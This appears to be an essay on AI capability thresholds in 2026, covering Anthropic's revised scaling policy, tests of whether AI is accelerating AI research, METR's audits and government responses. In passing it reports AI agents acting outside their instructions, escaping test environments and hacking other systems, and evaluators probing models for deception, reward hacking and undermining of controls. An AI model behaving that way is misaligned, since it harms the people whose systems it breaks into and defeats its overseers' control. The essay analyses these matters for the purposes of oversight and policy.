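Anthropic gives a serious argument for changing what it promises to do at a threshold. It previously committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It now argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may be less safe. A promise that a company would be unwise to keep is also a poor guide to what the company will do, so replacing the promise may be more honest.

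Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the February revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks of this kind had already served as a foundation for regulation, so a company's revision can affect more than its own plans.

These arguments are about whether the company should keep its promises, not whether a threshold still measures the same thing. Competition may explain why Anthropic would no longer pause alone, but not why a model that significantly helps weapon makers should no longer count as reaching a threshold.

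Stelling and colleagues found several earlier cases of companies weakening their commitments, and warned that outsiders can't tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a record of what changed and why. Anthropic publishes a record of changes. For at least a year after each revision, it could also report whether its models would have met the old threshold. This would take little extra work, since the company will usually have run the tests already, and it would show readers whether a model counts as below the threshold because the wording changed.

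### Five times the trend, or twice

The thresholds for automated research are unusual because they depend on the speed of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose a version that all three companies could accept, which is met when AI progresses at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. The factor of five comes from OpenAI's requirement that a new generation of model arrive in a fifth of the usual time.

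The test divides a company's recent pace of improvement by its pace in a fixed earlier period. The recent pace is the difference in score between the company's latest leading model and an earlier one released at least three months before it, divided by the time between them.

For Mythos Preview, the previous leading model was Opus 4.6, but it had come out only 61 days earlier. Anterola and colleagues therefore used Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier with a score of 145:

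(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year.

Their baseline is the pace between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 122 and 138:

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year.

The ratio is 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not meet the fivefold test, which would have required a score of about 175. Using Opus 4.6 despite the short interval gives 3.3, which is still too low. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart, but the result is fairly secure because even an error of three points in the gain would leave the ratio between 2.2 and 3.2.

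Anthropic's test requires only double the usual pace, but for longer. A year at double pace produces one extra year of progress. Three months at five times the usual pace produces 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual, which is also one extra year. Anterola and colleagues treat the two thresholds as equivalent in this sense.

They are very different as alarms, though. If the rate of progress tripled and stayed there, a company would gain two extra years of progress every year, and the fivefold test would never be triggered. Anterola and colleagues present the test as a minimum that every company should be willing to accept, which is reasonable, but it would be a poor early warning.

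The ratio of 2.7 met the numerical part of Anthropic's test, at least over those four months. But Anthropic also asks whether AI caused the gain. In April, it concluded that human research had produced Mythos Preview's improvement, so it did not treat the threshold as reached.

Knowing why progress has sped up helps to predict whether it will keep speeding up. But the cause matters much less to a hospital protecting its computers, because faster progress leaves it less time either way. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that faster progress might justify extra safety measures whatever its cause. Officials could use the plain ratio to plan defences and consider the cause only when forecasting.

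### Anthropic's answers in August and November

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk that a model would pursue harmful aims of its own in a high-stakes setting as "low", up from "very low", citing recent security incidents. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development more broadly.

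Anthropic reported early signs that AI was accelerating its research. Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company added to its products, and research was significantly faster as a result. Anthropic judged that the pace of progress had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before. Anthropic's clearest tests were saturated.

People still outscored models on some tests. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), reports that Model 2 completed 62.8% of a set of real research tasks from inside Anthropic, compared with 85% for the company's human researchers. This is reasonable evidence that Model 2 had not reached the threshold the other way, by being able to replace all of those researchers. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because a model can speed up a team without replacing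 anyone.

Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The private version also said it seemed plausible that the true figure was above 2, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

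"Less than 2" may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was. The decision also depended on the standard of proof. In 2025, Anthropic treated a biological threshold as reached because it could not rule out that a model had crossed it. Under the same standard, an estimate of 1.97 with a plausible value above 2 would have been enough to treat the automated research threshold as reached in August.

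METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR later estimated that the pace in the year to October was about double what it had been earlier, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to establish a doubling or rule one out.

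On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the filing was about the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement was about a single model.

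Allowing a decision based on expectations is sensible because, by the time a new model's score shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

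Even an alarm at exactly double the pace may be late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and estimates how much faster its researchers must be working:

1. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
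2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research is faster. Keeping up the new pace might therefore take about ten times as much labour.

Each step is uncertain, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower. Staff at Anthropic informally estimated a twelvefold gain, but the company had earlier found that staff exaggerated what Mythos Preview had done on its own. Still, the argument is a good reason to expect research work to speed up long before the threshold is reached. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. It could, for example, set an alert for when AI triples the work its researchers get done in controlled trials.

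### Slow climbs and sudden jumps

A threshold based on pace can miss a slow climb to a dangerous level. Mythos Preview scored 158.9 points on Anthropic's index, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Model 2 scored 162.8, according to figures that 新智元 credits to a social media user. Mythos Preview's score had changed since April because Anthropic had updated the index. The gain from Mythos Preview to Model 2 was 3.9 points in the 99 days from Mythos Preview's announcement to the report's cut-off date, or about 14 points a year.

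This was slightly slower than the baseline that Anterola and colleagues used, so progress over those three months would have triggered neither the fivefold nor the twofold test. Yet Model 2 was more capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. To catch this kind of progress, a developer needs a threshold for the level of ability.

Slow acceleration can also go unnoticed if the baseline moves, just as refitting the trend line hid the faster progress in the earlier CUSUM example. Anterola and colleagues therefore insist on a baseline from a fixed period.

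Anthropic's baseline can rise if the company decides that people, not AI, caused an acceleration. Suppose the fastest pace without significant help from AI is 16 points a year, so the threshold is 32. The pace then rises to 26 for three generations of models, and Anthropic concludes that AI contributed little. The baseline becomes 26 and the threshold becomes 52. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its acceleration in 2025, though it thought AI was a key factor in keeping progress fast. If it was wrong about the cause, it may have set the threshold too high for later years.

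Thresholds for the level of ability have the opposite weakness. They work well when models improve in small steps, because one model reaches the alert threshold and the developer has time to prepare before a later model reaches the second threshold. When a jump takes a model past both thresholds at once, the developer has a finished model and no safeguards ready. Testing during training would help. So would applying the stricter safeguards to every large new model until tests rule out the danger, which is expensive but doesn't require predicting the size of the next jump.

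Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, so a gradual rise in capability should eventually appear in one. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks in certain areas. These analyses should reveal a jump that happens between regular reports. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and the 30 days start only once it decides that an internal model meets that standard.

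## After the alarm: independent checks and official responses

An alarm can cost an AI developer months of sales or win it publicity, so outsiders have reason to doubt the developer both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. To check its judgment, an evaluator needs access to the model and the company's data, enough time to study both, and the right to publish the result.

### What outside evaluators can see

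Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before release and without their safeguards. Its tasks are private and it built its own simulated networks, so its errors should differ from the developer's. But Britain has no dedicated AI law, and AISI depends on companies to share their models. AISI can also receive the wrong version when it gets early access. It first tested a checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

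Tests just before release also come late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before the public can. The break-in at Hugging Face happened at this stage. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the model alone doesn't reveal those procedures.

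From late August 2026, news of AI agents acting outside their instructions came out every week or two, which strengthened calls for independent checks. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes Anthropic's October offer, under which six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators.

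Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee level" access. The pilot that OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

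The assignments are fairly narrow. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may also publicly explain the limits OpenAI placed on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the pilot plausibly meets the pledge that OpenAI and other companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but falls short of Altman's own promise.

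These assessments would do little to confirm a capability jump, because they cover a model's aims, its safeguards and the company's monitoring. An assessor could do this well and still not learn whether the capabilities of OpenAI's newest model were above the trend.

### What access adds, and what readers still can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices of method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave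 1.4.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the slope had not changed. Inside access added data on Anthropic's recent unreleased models, which raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that argument much harder to sustain. METR also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

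Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the information could speed up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable because a guide to faster AI research could increase the danger METR was measuring. But with the evidence redacted, the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, as it did before.

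AP (2026) calls METR "an independent monitoring group". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes this, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

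The objection that METR lacks authority is correct, because it can only publish its findings. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those regulators can punish the banks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can ask for an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. The effect of METR's social ties is harder to judge, but they did not stop it from publishing a critical review in May.

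### METR's review of the February risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion.

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the employees believed it met the threshold.

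The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have ticked it. By the criterion formula given earlier, if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the chance passes 1%. This survey could not show whether the chance was above that threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

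Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. Questioning only the people who raised an alarm can remove false alarms but can't reveal missed ones, and any of the other 11 might have misread the question too.

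One of the five never directly gave the lower answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a no. METR thought it would have been accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

The survey's wording was also biased towards a reassuring result, since one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR doubted that staff could answer accurately even with neutral wording, because its own trials had shown that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their work.

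METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. The company also treated AI research as an early proxy for dangerous work in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but needed an explicit argument.

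Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A developer can therefore be right not to raise an alarm even if its method would miss the next dangerous model.

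On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review. The second left out the complaint about the miscounted answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. It also left out a smaller complaint that Anthropic had omitted the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. It kept the main objections to the survey and the reasoning. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms of this early review, but it let METR publish and redacted nothing.

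### How long confirmation takes

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 20 days before METR sent those versions, and the review did not cover it. Other checks in 2026 had similar delays:

| Outside check | Starting point | Public result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the February risk report | Opus 4.6 released, 5 February | May | About 3 months |
| AISI on the pace of hacking ability | Estimate made, February | May | About 3 months |
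| METR on Anthropic's July models | Report's cut-off date, 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Conclusion reached, 23 September | 9 November | 47 days |
| AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra | Model released, mid-November | 1 December | About 2 weeks |

The delays are only roughly comparable because they are measured from different starting points. The fastest check tested whether a model could take over a network that AISI had already built. The slowest check, of whether AI was accelerating a company's research, required private data and a negotiation over what to publish. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they would have about doubled during those 113 days.

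If a suitable test is ready, a government can therefore hope to confirm within weeks that a model has reached a dangerous level. But it will probably have to decide how to respond to a change in the rate of progress before anyone outside the company has confirmed it.

### What governments did, and what prompted them

In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this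 amounts to licensing in practice.

It is hard to tell what evidence prompted these steps. The framework came two months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, so test results on hacking probably prompted it. The export-control order came three days after the release of Mythos 5, which suggests that it was a response to the new model. Officials may also have been responding to the models' break-ins, if they knew about them before the companies disclosed them in July. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were still keeping the framework's details secret.

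The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August, the date the EU's AI Act had set long before. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). By mid-October, it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, in response to incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

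The Act's exemption for research may limit those investigations. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) cites lawyers who argue that the exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones over the testing stage, when the incidents occurred.

A public warning can produce opposite reactions. Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that after a former Anthropic employee warned in September of human extinction, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said people should take such fears seriously and called testing "good but clearly insufficient". Narayan wanted countries to build up their defences, and was more worried about hacking than extinction. President Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax.

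| Official step in 2026 | Date | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | June | Probably test results |
| US order to withdraw two models | 12 June | Probably a new model |
| EU powers take effect | 2 August | A date in the law |
| UK minister calls for stronger defences | September | A warning |
| EU questions to two developers | By mid-October | Incidents |
| UK agency advises patching within hours | December | A test |

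As far as the public record shows, no government took any of these steps because a model had crossed a capability threshold set in advance. OpenAI's precautionary pause in August was a response to a threshold the company itself had written.

### Missing comparisons and hidden alarms

Nobody can tell from this record whether the American withdrawal helped. The models were unavailable for 19 days, and no disaster followed their return. Anthropic or the government may have fixed a real danger in that time, the models may never have been dangerous enough to justify the order, or everyone may have been lucky. The MERIT trial could compare its results with those from 11 hospitals that had no new emergency team, but the nearest comparison here, GPT-5.6, also had a restricted release.

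The public also sees some alarms late or toned down, and may never learn of others. Brinsa writes that METR thought Anthropic's public August report would have been more informative if it had described the acceleration as "roughly two" rather than "less than two". Suppose developers privately tell officials about 20 alarms, officials act on five, and only those five become public. The government will seem to outsiders to respond to every alarm. They can't find out whether the other 15 were false or whether officials ignored something serious.

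### Fixed triggers or general preparedness

One way to make responses more consistent is to decide on them in advance. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry of "if-then" plans. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file the threshold at which they would act, the action they would take and the resources they had set aside for it. A company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. Each organisation could then see, before a crisis began, what the others intended to do.

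Mengesha acknowledges that false alarms from a badly set threshold create pressure to relax the rules. Companies also have a reason to resist precise triggers, because vague ones leave them free to decide later.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, emphasise instead that people who disagree about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, may not act at all. They cite experiments based on climate negotiations. In an invented version, each of four players loses $20 unless their joint fund reaches a target. If the target is known to be $20 and the others have paid $15, the fourth player will pay $5 to avoid losing $20. If the target could equally well be anything from $0 to $40, the same $5 cuts the chance of losing the $20 by only 12.5 percentage points, which is worth $2.50 to that player. Each player then does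 better by not paying, even though all four would gain if everyone paid.

They therefore want governments to build capacities that would help in many possible futures. Their method has three steps:

1. Planners collect varied scenarios of AI-enabled cyber attacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power.
2. They rate each government capacity in each scenario. Would it help, could officials improvise it in time, is there a substitute, and what harm might it do?
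3. They rank the capacities under several goals, such as doing well in most scenarios or preventing the worst ones.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most goals. If this result holds, governments could begin that work before they agree on how likely each danger is. But restricting the release or use of a model ranked first when only capacities that could decisively stop a crisis counted. The ratings also suggested that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capacities in advance.

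These results are weak evidence because Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capacities, each at most twice, and made the judgements themselves. They present the pilot as a demonstration of the method, and concede that it doesn't specify when a government should pay for a capacity it needs only in some futures.

The 2026 record partly supports their worry about thresholds. People could have argued in good faith for months about whether Anthropic had doubled its pace, because METR's interval could not settle the question. But a rule that set the standard of proof as well as the threshold would prevent much of that argument.

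The record better supports their case for building capacity. The American government could withdraw two models within days because it already had export-control powers. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra quickly because it had spent five months building a network. The Commission's new powers had not yet taken effect when the companies disclosed their models' break-ins in July.

But officials did not act promptly even when they had the power to. The Commission received its powers in August, had reportedly sent questions by mid-October and might open investigations in December. A fixed rule could have required it to send the questions within, say, two weeks of a disclosed break-in. That would have taken little effort, and the Commission could have dropped the matter if the answers were satisfactory. A wrong decision about banning a model would do much more harm, so there is a stronger case for leaving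 that decision to people who can weigh evidence the rule's writers did not foresee.

The two approaches can work together, and Mengesha co-wrote both papers. At Kaiser Permanente, a risk score triggered each review, and the hospitals had already hired and trained the remote nurses who carried it out.
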